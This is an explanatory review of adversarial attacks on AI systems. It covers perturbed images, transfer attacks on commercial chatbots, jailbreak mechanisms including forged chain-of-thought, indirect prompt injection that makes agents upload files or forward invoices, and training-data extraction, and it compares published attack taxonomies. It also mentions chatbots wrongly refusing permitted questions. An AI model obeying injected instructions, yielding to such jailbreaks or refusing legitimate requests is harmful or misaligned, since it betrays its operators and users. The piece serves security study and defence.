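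For an image classifier, A(x) contains only the correct label. The closeness test fills in A for new inputs with little effort, by copying the label from a neighbour. Language models need a different kind of rule. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a classifier should keep its answer stable under small changes, while a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. They represent harm by a function h, which is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other. The rule for every prompt is then h(y) = 0, where y is now the model's answer.

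Rando and colleagues point out that the closeness test isn't needed for jailbreaks. Researchers limited attacks on classifiers to small changes because a large change can alter the correct label. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, for example, isn't an attack. Harmful text is considered a wrong output for any prompt, so there is no reason to limit how far a jailbreak can differ from an ordinary request.

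The function h is hard to write down, because the same text can be acceptable in one conversation and harmful in another. "Bleach and descaler together release chlorine gas" is a helpful warning to the tenant and a dangerous hint to someone who has just said he wants to hurt his flatmate. Rando and colleagues argue that "harmful" has no formal definition, so whether an attack succeeded is partly a matter of opinion. Early researchers searched the output for fixed phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge, but the judge has the same problem, and its verdict can depend heavily on what it sees. In *SoK* (2025), an automated judge marked 83–94% of outputs as harmful when it saw the attacker's full prompt and 3–18% of the same outputs when it saw only the plain request. People have trouble too, since someone without the right training can't tell whether bomb instructions would work.

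A model can break a rule without having a weakness worth fixing. If a user types out a harmful paragraph and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user learns nothing from it. Rando and colleagues use this example to argue that the field has no agreed standard for what counts as a valid adversarial input.

Even where written rules exist, the people who wrote them may disagree. If a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only bank accounts and a customer gets it to write a wedding speech, the output breaks the bank's rule, but the company that trained the model would see nothing wrong with it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that developers train models towards different objectives, and that some benchmarks treat respect for copyright as a security property. A model can therefore fail a test by breaking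 a rule that its developer never adopted.

Often no written rule applies. The landlords' association that runs the tenant's chatbot probably never wrote "do not recommend mixing bleach with acid", but almost anyone would call the answer wrong because the association obviously did not want to poison its tenants. In such cases somebody has to judge afterwards what the operator intended. Usually that is the operator, who receives the complaint and can change the system.

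However, the operator is not a neutral judge. A company may decide that an embarrassing but harmless joke broke its rules, yet overlook an answer that hurt someone who never complained. The company can at least limit hindsight bias by recording which rule each output broke or, if there was no rule, saying so and naming who made the decision.

Wrongful refusals are the hardest case, such as when a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse how much paracetamol is dangerous. Momcilovic and colleagues leave open whether such refusals count as unintended output. They should count whenever the operator deployed the system to answer that kind of question. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every request would be judged to have produced no unintended output.

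### The four inputs under each test

| Input | Closeness: a tiny change to a correctly handled input altered the answer | Intent: the sender wanted a failure | Specification: the output was unacceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image of a stop sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adversarial and bad |
| Natural photograph of an alligator | No, since there is no original to compare | No, unless someone picked it to fool the model | Yes | Bad only |
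| Innocent question about mould | No, since nobody altered it | No | Yes, although perhaps under no written rule | Bad only |
| Refused request to break into an account | No, since the answer was correct | Yes | No | Adversarial only |

The tenant meant no harm but received a dangerous answer, while the man who wanted to read his ex-partner's email received a safe one. Someone who judged the chatbot only by its users' intentions would flag the second exchange, in which it behaved well, and miss the first, in which its answer could have injured somebody.

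Some of these entries could change. If the man sends the same request fifty times and the chatbot complies once, the input becomes bad as well as adversarial. If someone reads about the tenant's question and reuses it to get poisonous advice published under the association's name, the same words become an attack.

### Which test suits which team

A security team should use the intent test, but since it can't know for certain what a sender intended, it can ask whether somebody would gain by sending the input deliberately. It should keep a record of the refused request, because the man may reword it and try again. It should also look at the tenant's question, since an attacker could use any weakness that an innocent user finds by accident.

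A quality team needs the specification test, because customers suffer from a wrong answer whoever caused it. The team would put the alligator, the stop sign and the bleach on the same list, leave out the refused request, and give priority to the errors that ordinary users meet most often. Priorities differ in security, because an error that almost never occurs by chance can still be easy to trigger on purpose. Goodfellow, who co-authored the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but dissents from part of it, explains that in security it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against other models.

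The two teams can weigh these concerns against each other. If attackers send a share q of all inputs, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) · e₀ + q · e₁

where e₀ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and e₁ is the rate under attack. A defence often lowers e₁ and raises e₀, so whether it is worth having depends on q. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended image classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure applies to one type of attack on one set of models, but any team can do the same calculation with its own numbers.

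The closeness test is useful for comparing image classifiers because, with p and ε fixed, a computer can check thousands of images and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who popularised the test meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. So far the best solutions mostly have not, which is a reason to be careful about calling the results security.

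The test is much less useful for studying chatbots, because a jailbreak need not resemble any ordinary request. Researchers instead have to publish a specification that gives the list of forbidden outputs and the exact method of judging them, so that laboratories reporting different success rates can check whether they were counting the same thing.

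## How do the main kinds of adversarial input work?

An adversarial input exploits some property of the system that processes it. An image classifier adds up thousands of small signals, while a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, so a defence that helps one often does nothing for the other. The evidence also varies in age. Some of the best-documented bugs in machine learning code date from 2016, while researchers tested image attacks on commercial models as recently as August 2026.

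### Small changes that add up

A simple image classifier might multiply each of a picture's 10,000 brightness values by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the picture "stop sign". Otherwise it labels it "speed limit sign".

An attacker who knows the weights can lower each value slightly where the weight is positive and raise it slightly where the weight is negative. If no value moves by more than ε, the total can fall by as much as

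ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. With 10,000 values, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the fall is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. A picture that scored 6 now scores −4 and gets the wrong label, although no single value has moved by more than 0.01.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has magnitude 0.1, random noise typically moves the total by only about 0.1.

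This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Others had suggested that neural networks made these errors because they were too nonlinear. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that the networks were too linear, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The argument also explains why large inputs are so exposed. Even if the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same, a picture with more pixels allows a larger total shift in the network's output.

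"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% wrong when the pixel values were changed by a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable. The calculation is only approximate for a deep network, but one such network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training a network on altered digits cut its error rate on them to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, as one would expect if the direction of the change matters much more than its size.

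The argument is exact for linear models but has held up less well for deep networks. Many deep networks are made of linear pieces, and the argument assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between them usually crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This finding weakens the explanation, but the attack still works in practice.

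A newer explanation is that adversarial inputs exploit superposition, the overlap that occurs when a model has too few dimensions to give each class an independent direction. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, describes each picture with 512 internal numbers but must choose among 1,000 classes, so the classes' directions overlap. A change that raises one class's score therefore also raises or lowers others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects into a large change in the scores.

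Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built toy networks in which they could control the overlap between features. With enough room for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With too little room, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

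The results for real image classifiers were less consistent. When the researchers forced a classifier to describe ten classes with two numbers, the overlaps predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can too.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network's features overlap, may even be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their evidence is strongest in toy models, where changing either the overlap or the vulnerability changed the other. In ResNet-18 they showed only that changing the vulnerability changed the overlap, so it remains open whether reducing the overlap would protect a full-sized network. They also say the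 field has no consensus on the mechanism, which still seems right.

### How attackers find the change

An attacker with white-box access to a deep network can calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. No single list of weights in the network gives these values directly. Standard software can already calculate the gradient, because training uses almost the same calculation to adjust the weights.

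Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced a method that moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that increases the model's error. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the allowed limit, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted image. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps and restarted the search five times for each image, since a search can get stuck.

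An attacker without access to a model's internals can search for an adversarial input by sending queries. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker makes small changes to the input and keeps those that move the score in the right direction. Testing 10,000 pixels one at a time would take about 10,000 queries for a single step, so practical attacks change many pixels together. If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label.

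These searches need many queries, which gives the operator a chance to notice them. The defences Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list include query rate limits and checks for unusual traffic. People who jailbreak chatbots do a similar search by hand when they reword a request after each refusal.

An attacker can avoid most of those queries with a transfer attack, which is developed on an open model and then used against a closed one. It works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses, and Stevinson and colleagues found a reason why they might. They trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. When the training data had little structure, the two networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, but 98% did when the data strongly constrained the arrangement. Companies train their models on broadly similar pictures and text, so some overlap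 in weaknesses is unsurprising.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to make commercial chatbots describe one picture as if it were another. They paired each source picture with an unrelated target and altered the source within a small limit until several open image models represented it much like the target. They compared both the overall summary of each picture and its smaller regions, and varied the brightness and colour balance during the search so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one model. They then asked the chatbots to describe the altered picture.

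In August 2026 they tested five recent models on 1,000 pairs each:

| Model | Success rate of the better of two older methods | Success rate of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new method had an average success rate of 66.7%. Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. The method misled GPT-5.5 69.6% of the time and the three GPT-5.6 models less often, but it misled Gemini 3.7 Flash slightly more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models in a different test, which asked whether a picture and a caption matched.

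Cleaning up the picture first helps somewhat. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, and the best of six treatments, a program that tries to remove adversarial noise, reduced it to 58.7%.

In the best-known picture from the 2014 paper, a classifier mistook a slightly altered image of a panda for a gibbon. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026) shows an altered image of a panda that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described as a dog when accessed through the web pages ordinary customers use. This is a chosen example, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work. A wrong description does little harm in a chat, but could do more if software acts on it, for example by approving an insurance claim based on a photo of a damaged car.

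### Why jailbreaks work

A classifier that misreads a stop sign has made an error, but a jailbroken chatbot usually does something it is capable of doing. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, so it can write about almost anything, including harmful subjects. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process.

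Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". The developer rewards the model for predicting likely text, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets these goals against one another. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with a willing phrase. Training has rewarded the model for following such harmless-looking instructions, and a refusal is unlikely to come after a willing opening. When Wei and colleagues replaced that opening with "Hello!", the attack on GPT-4 stopped working. In another attack, they imposed style rules that ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal. Reversing those rules produced no forbidden answers.

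The other weakness is a gap in coverage called mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned from the web to read an unusual encoding, while nearly all its examples of refusal were in ordinary sentences. It can then decode a request disguised in that encoding and answer it, because its training never linked that kind of text with refusing.

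Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' red teaming, and on more than 96% of all the requests tested. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The two-part explanation has held up better than the numbers, but it is still a hypothesis. If small changes to a prompt switch an attack on and off, that is good evidence about what matters in the prompt, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures remain poorly understood.

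More recent tests fit the idea of a coverage gap. *PHANTOM* (2026) compares models on several families of image-based jailbreaks. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly robust to the family that worked best on almost every other model, but particularly vulnerable to a different one. A developer who tested only the first family would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found that combining familiar techniques could work where one technique alone mostly failed. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, one technique had a success rate of 14.3%, and three together reached 71.4%. One particular pair also reached 71.4%, so adding more techniques did not always help. The test was small, with 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two percentages correspond to success in one category and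 in five. Shida and colleagues think that combined demands overload the model's capacity to check for safety, but they did not measure any overload. A simpler reading is that safety training had included few such combinations.

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) describes how many jailbreaks present a situation in which these norms seem to conflict. A person who feels manipulated can stop and consider which norm matters more, but Millière argues that current training gives models only shallow habits, such as refusing certain kinds of request, and no general ability to weigh norms.

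Newer "reasoning" models write out a chain of thought, which may include a safety check, before they answer. Millière thinks this has not solved the problem and may create new weaknesses. Research on prompt injection has since found one such weakness.

### Why hidden instructions work

The email assistant forwarded the manager's invoices because it could not reliably distinguish her instructions from the text of a stranger's message. David C compares such a model to a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that uses its special privileges on behalf of someone who has none. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable".

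The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications.

To mark off outside text, developers label each passage with a role, such as system prompt, user, model reasoning or tool output, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to see whether these labels have the intended effect. They placed the same passages of web text under each of five role labels and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only differences caused by the labels.

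The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's written reasoning. With the correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The style of the passages had produced the same internal signal as the label, and when the two disagreed, the style had more influence than the label.

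The same happened in four open models when Ye and colleagues labeled text that sounded like a user as tool output. The probe rated the text 76–88% likely to be the user's and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's. The email assistant faces this situation when its mail tool returns a message containing a stranger's command, phrased just as the manager might phrase it.

To test whether this confusion matters in an attack, they asked an agent to summarise web pages, some of which contained a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but varied the surrounding text in 212 ways, sometimes including a claim that the command came from the user. Before the agent wrote anything, the probe rated how much the command resembled a user's words. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest ratings and 70% in the group with the highest.

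Ye and colleagues also imitated the model's own reasoning, which turned the method into a jailbreak. They added a passage to a harmful request that was written like a chain of thought and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, had failed on only 0–4% of 313 harmful requests when given the plain requests or standard jailbreaks. With the imitation reasoning, the GPT-5 models failed on 17–52% and the other three on more than 80%.

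The content of the reasoning hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the passages in a different style and kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. That drop is hard to explain if the argument was what persuaded the model.

This is the best available account of why prompt injection works on recent models, but the researchers could only use the probe on open models of moderate size, because they needed to see the internal activity. They also tested the attacks on their own agent, so the success rates don't measure how often attackers succeed against real products.

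The account explains why labels alone are a weak defence, and it supports David C's advice to limit what a model can do while it reads a stranger's text. This would be less convenient for the manager, since the assistant could no longer read an enquiry and answer it in one step.

### Inputs that waste computing resources

Some attackers want to make the system slow or expensive, regardless of what it answers. A language model needs more computation for longer inputs and outputs, and an agent may repeat the whole process dozens of times. The operator usually pays for each token, so an attacker can run up a large bill without crashing anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this a "denial-of-wallet" attack.

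Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that made image and language models use as much energy as possible, and raised consumption by a factor of 10 to 200. For language models, they did this partly by finding text that splits into an unusually large number of tokens for its length. Preventing this requires a limit on tokens rather than characters.

Reasoning models have made the problem worse, because they reason for longer when the material looks harder. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid laborious but harmless puzzles in documents that a model would retrieve. The models worked on the puzzles and still answered the user's question correctly, so neither the user nor a filter for harmful output would notice anything odd. In the worst case, the models took 46 times as long. The study covered OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer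 models have replaced, but any system that varies how long it reasons is open to the same kind of attack. An operator can cap the reasoning for each request, but this worsens the answers to questions that really are hard.

### Inputs that draw out private data

A language model memorises some of its training text almost word for word. This is most likely for passages that appeared many times in the data, but it can also happen with rare strings, such as a name next to a phone number. If the model begins to reproduce such a passage, the most probable next token is the next token of the original.

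In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected the passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were copied from the training data, and some contained people's contact details.

Chatbots are trained to answer questions rather than simply continue a text, but they protect their training data less well than this seemed to suggest. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that a repetitive task eventually caused ChatGPT to drop its conversational style and produce raw text, some of it from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. The chatbot's training had hidden the memorised text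 without removing it, much as safety training leaves a model able to write the answers it refuses to give. The result concerns a 2023 model and does not show how often current models reveal training data.

Much private data is outside the model's parameters, for example in the system prompt, in retrieved documents or in another customer's stored conversation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that each place needs its own protection. Removing duplicates from the training data, for instance, does not stop a chatbot from revealing everyone's payslips if it can retrieve them. They also advise developers to assume that users may eventually read the system prompt, and to keep passwords out of it.

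### Inputs that exploit bugs in the surrounding code

Before a model processes a photograph, ordinary software has to open the file, decode it and turn it into numbers. An attacker who finds a bug in that software may not need to attack the model.

In *Summoning Demons* (2017), Stevens, Hong and colleagues searched for such bugs with a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program millions of slightly altered files and records which ones make it crash. A fuzzer would normally miss a wrong prediction because it doesn't cause a crash, so the researchers added a line of code that deliberately crashed the program whenever it gave the wrong answer.

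One of their targets was OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. They started with a head-and-shoulders photograph in which OpenCV detected a face, and had the fuzzer change the file until OpenCV no longer detected one. After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV did not. OpenCV drew only part of the picture, so its face detector found nothing. The method worked in all five trials.

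Even a detector with no weaknesses would have failed, because the face never reached it, so adversarial training could not have helped. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, opening every file in a second image library first. This caught all but 7 of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, but it let the face photograph through because the file was valid.

Another bug gave attackers more power than an adversarial example could. Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour, used a separate library to unpack compressed files. A flaw in that library let a corrupted archive change Malheur's record of other people's files in memory, so an attacker could cause errors on inputs they had never touched. The library's maintainers fixed the flaw in May 2016.

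The team found seven bugs and could exploit six. Three received CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software flaws, because they allowed an attacker to crash a program or run code on the machine. The bugs that only distorted the model's results received none, and maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing. Stevens and colleagues saw this as a sign that the security community did not yet understand such bugs.

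These cases are old, but the problem persists in the software that runs language models. In November 2025, the maintainers of vLLM, a popular program for serving them, disclosed CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in the code that loads pre-processed prompts. A malformed prompt could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. Unlike most weaknesses in this section, this one could be fixed by installing the new version.

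### Rare tokens that someone noticed by accident

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying how GPT models represent tokens, the entries in their vocabulary. Each token is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. When they grouped tokens with similar embeddings, they kept finding odd strings near the centre of all the embeddings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, the models gave a different word, evaded the request or replied with insults. Nobody had designed the strings to cause a failure, so they were not adversarial inputs at first.

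The probable explanation is that a developer first creates the vocabulary by scanning a body of text for common strings, and later trains the model, often on different or more carefully filtered text. The user had posted so often in a forum where people count upwards together that the name was given its own token. If the training text then left out most of those posts, the token would hardly ever have appeared in training. Its embedding would have stayed close to its random starting value, and the model would have learned almost nothing about how to respond to it.

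Such a token resembles a backdoor trigger because it is a rare string that sets off behaviour ordinary testing would not reveal, but no attacker planted it. Once the strings were public, however, anyone could use them on purpose, for example to disrupt a program that has to copy or summarise a user's text.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found poorly trained tokens in a wide range of open models, which showed that the fault was not limited to OpenAI. They used each model's parameters to identify likely candidates, then confirmed them by asking the model to repeat them. OpenAI changed its vocabulary for later models, which removed the original strings but not the underlying cause. Soon after it released GPT-4o in May 2024, users found that the new vocabulary contained long Chinese phrases from spam websites.

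A developer can now run this check before release and then remove the faulty tokens or block them at the input. Rare tokens are easier to deal with than jailbreaks because a vocabulary is finite and a program can check all of it.

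## How do the published taxonomies classify attacks?

A program can check every token in a model's vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible attack on a model. Security teams therefore sort attacks into classes and try to test or defend against each class. The published sorting schemes, or taxonomies, have very different classes, mostly because their authors had different jobs in mind:

- NIST's authors wanted a common language for people who write standards and manage risk.
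- MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built its ATLAS catalogue for security analysts who need to follow an attacker's steps.
- OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, wrote its list for developers who have to decide what to fix.
- MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, needed classes from which it could draw a balanced set of test prompts.

### NIST: what the attacker violates

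Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five things: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The index to their March 2025 edition first separates predictive from generative AI, then groups attacks by goal:

- Availability violations make the system slow, unreliable or unusable.
- Integrity violations make it produce wrong outputs.
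- Privacy compromises reveal information that should stay private.
- Misuse violations get a system to do something its owner tried to prevent. This class exists only for generative AI.
- Supply chain attacks tamper with a component, such as a model, before the victim receives it.

Supply chain attacks fit the list awkwardly, because the name describes how an attack arrives and not what it violates.

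Prompt injection appears under four of the five headings, with the same identifier each time (NISTAML.018). Indirect prompt injection has its own identifier (NISTAML.015) and appears under availability, integrity and privacy. The same technique can appear under several headings because the taxonomy sorts attacks by goal. For example, hidden text in an email could make an assistant useless, falsify its summary or make it leak a file. The puzzles that researchers hid in documents to make reasoning models waste time would count as indirect prompt injection under availability.

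A manager who asks how a chatbot could leak data can look under privacy compromises for generative AI and find nine entries. The index is much less useful for counting attacks, because prompt injection would be counted four times.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also criticizes the overlaps. It points out that model poisoning has three identifiers, depending on the goal and type of system, and that "Misaligned Outputs" and "Indirect Prompt Injection" describe the same attacks from different angles. The guide classifies attacks into eleven types by technical method. One of these, prompt injection, corresponds to six NIST entries and four ATLAS techniques. Because the types don't show the attacker's goal, the guide separately links each one to its effects on a system.

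### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some point in the attack, and a technique is a method of achieving it. Techniques include "LLM Prompt Injection" and "Cost Harvesting", which covers attempts to run up the victim's computing bill. An attack usually takes several steps, so an analyst can describe it as a series of techniques and doesn't have to choose one.

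Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created ATLAS because security models for ordinary software miss some routes of attack that AI opens up. ATLAS changes often. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). ATLAS had reached version 5.5.0 by the time ThreatConnect, a security software company, published its *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*. ThreatConnect's product covered 16 tactics, 97 techniques and 58 sub-techniques, although MITRE's own totals may differ.

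Version 5.0.0 also introduced a rating of the evidence for each technique. A rating of "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The ratings help a company with a small security team set priorities, since it may reasonably put a technique that has worked only in the laboratory below one that has worked outside it.

### OWASP: what could go wrong

The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists risks including prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, system prompt leakage and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its job needs. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the list for its clear advice, but note that it gives little information about what an attacker must be able to do.

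The entries are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is an attack, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design mistake that makes other attacks worse. Misinformation is also on the list, though a model can give false answers with no attacker involved. Mixing categories like this would be a serious fault in a scheme for labelling attacks, but it matters less in a checklist, because an overlap between two risks does no harm to a developer who works through all ten.

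### MLCommons 0.7: how the prompt works

Benchmark designers need categories that don't overlap. Suppose a chatbot gives forbidden answers to 50% of encoded requests and 10% of role-play requests. A test with 80 encoded and 20 role-play prompts would report a failure rate of 42%. If next year's test reversed the proportions, the rate would fall to 18% even if the chatbot hadn't changed. The designers can tell that the mix of prompts caused the drop only if they know how many of each kind they used.

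Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, therefore classify jailbreaks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt gets past a model's safeguards. They argue that risk-based schemes, among which they include NIST's and OWASP's, put quite different methods under one label. Their scheme has four families:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request, for example by rewording it or misspelling words, and keeps its meaning.
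- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code, special characters or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a character without them.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, such as harmless context placed ahead of a harmful request.

The families divide into eight categories and 17 leaves, the lowest level of the tree. Every prompt must belong to exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism, which requires careful rules. For instance, replacing letters with lookalike characters counts as perturbation, while inserting invisible characters counts as encoding abuse.

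Because of the single-leaf rule, Maple and colleagues leave out prompts that combine techniques with no dominant one, although Shida and colleagues showed that combinations can be effective. Maple and colleagues also exclude multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages and indirect prompt injection. They clearly state these limits, which make the tests easier to repeat.

MLCommons (2026) describes version 0.7 as groundwork, not a benchmark. Later that year, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark built on the same taxonomy, without revising it.

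### From 932 papers to 507 types of attack

The MLCommons scheme deliberately covers a small area. In May 2026, four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks published a much wider taxonomy in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) and used it to find what the public benchmarks leave untested. They started with 932 papers, dated early 2023 to April 2026, from a database maintained by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models.

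The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and list every named attack on a deployed model. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 papers and none in the other 69. The researchers then merged different names for the same attack into 2,521 groups, partly by using more than 50 hand-made groups of variants. Gemini assigned 95.2% of the attack groups to the leaves of a tree that the researchers had designed, and simple name matching placed the rest. The researchers reviewed and dropped 161 groups that fitted no leaf, many because they were not attacks or were out of scope.

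The tree has 507 leaves. Jailbreaks account for 316, prompt injection for 47, information disclosure for 35, service disruption for 26 and interference with how the model generates text for six. The remaining 77 are methods of discovering attacks, such as using a second language model to write jailbreaks.

The merging showed how inconsistently researchers name attacks. One popular method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply when the attacker adds it to a request. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and another method, AutoDAN, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. Anyone who searches for only one name will miss relevant work and may present an old attack as new. Iyer and colleagues corrected 33 false claims of novelty in their data, although some came from the extraction process rather than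 the papers themselves.

Conversely, some labels cover many methods. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more techniques, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. So the number of attacks could reasonably be 6,366, 2,521 or 507, depending on what counts as one attack.

### The grid of targets and techniques

To compare benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues placed the 507 leaves in a grid whose four rows are the attacker's possible targets. The rows come from STRIDE, an established checklist of software threats whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Iyer and colleagues left out spoofing (posing as someone else) and repudiation (denying that one did something) because they consider neither relevant to attacks on a deployed model. Leaving out spoofing is debatable, since a stranger's text that passes for the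 user's, as in the tests by Ye and colleagues, closely resembles it. The grid does include such attacks, but under technique.

The six columns are techniques, and each one corresponds to the defence that the attack gets past:

- Instructional attacks get past the model's ranking of whose instructions matter most.
- Persuasion gets past safety training.
- Obfuscation gets past input filters.
- Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to get past safeguards designed for text.
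- Indirect injection gets past the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.
- Attacks on model internals bypass the prompt-level defences, for example by altering the model's activity while it runs.

The numbers below are leaves. Bold marks the cells that at least one of three leading benchmarks tests.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
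|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Information exfiltration (data theft) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

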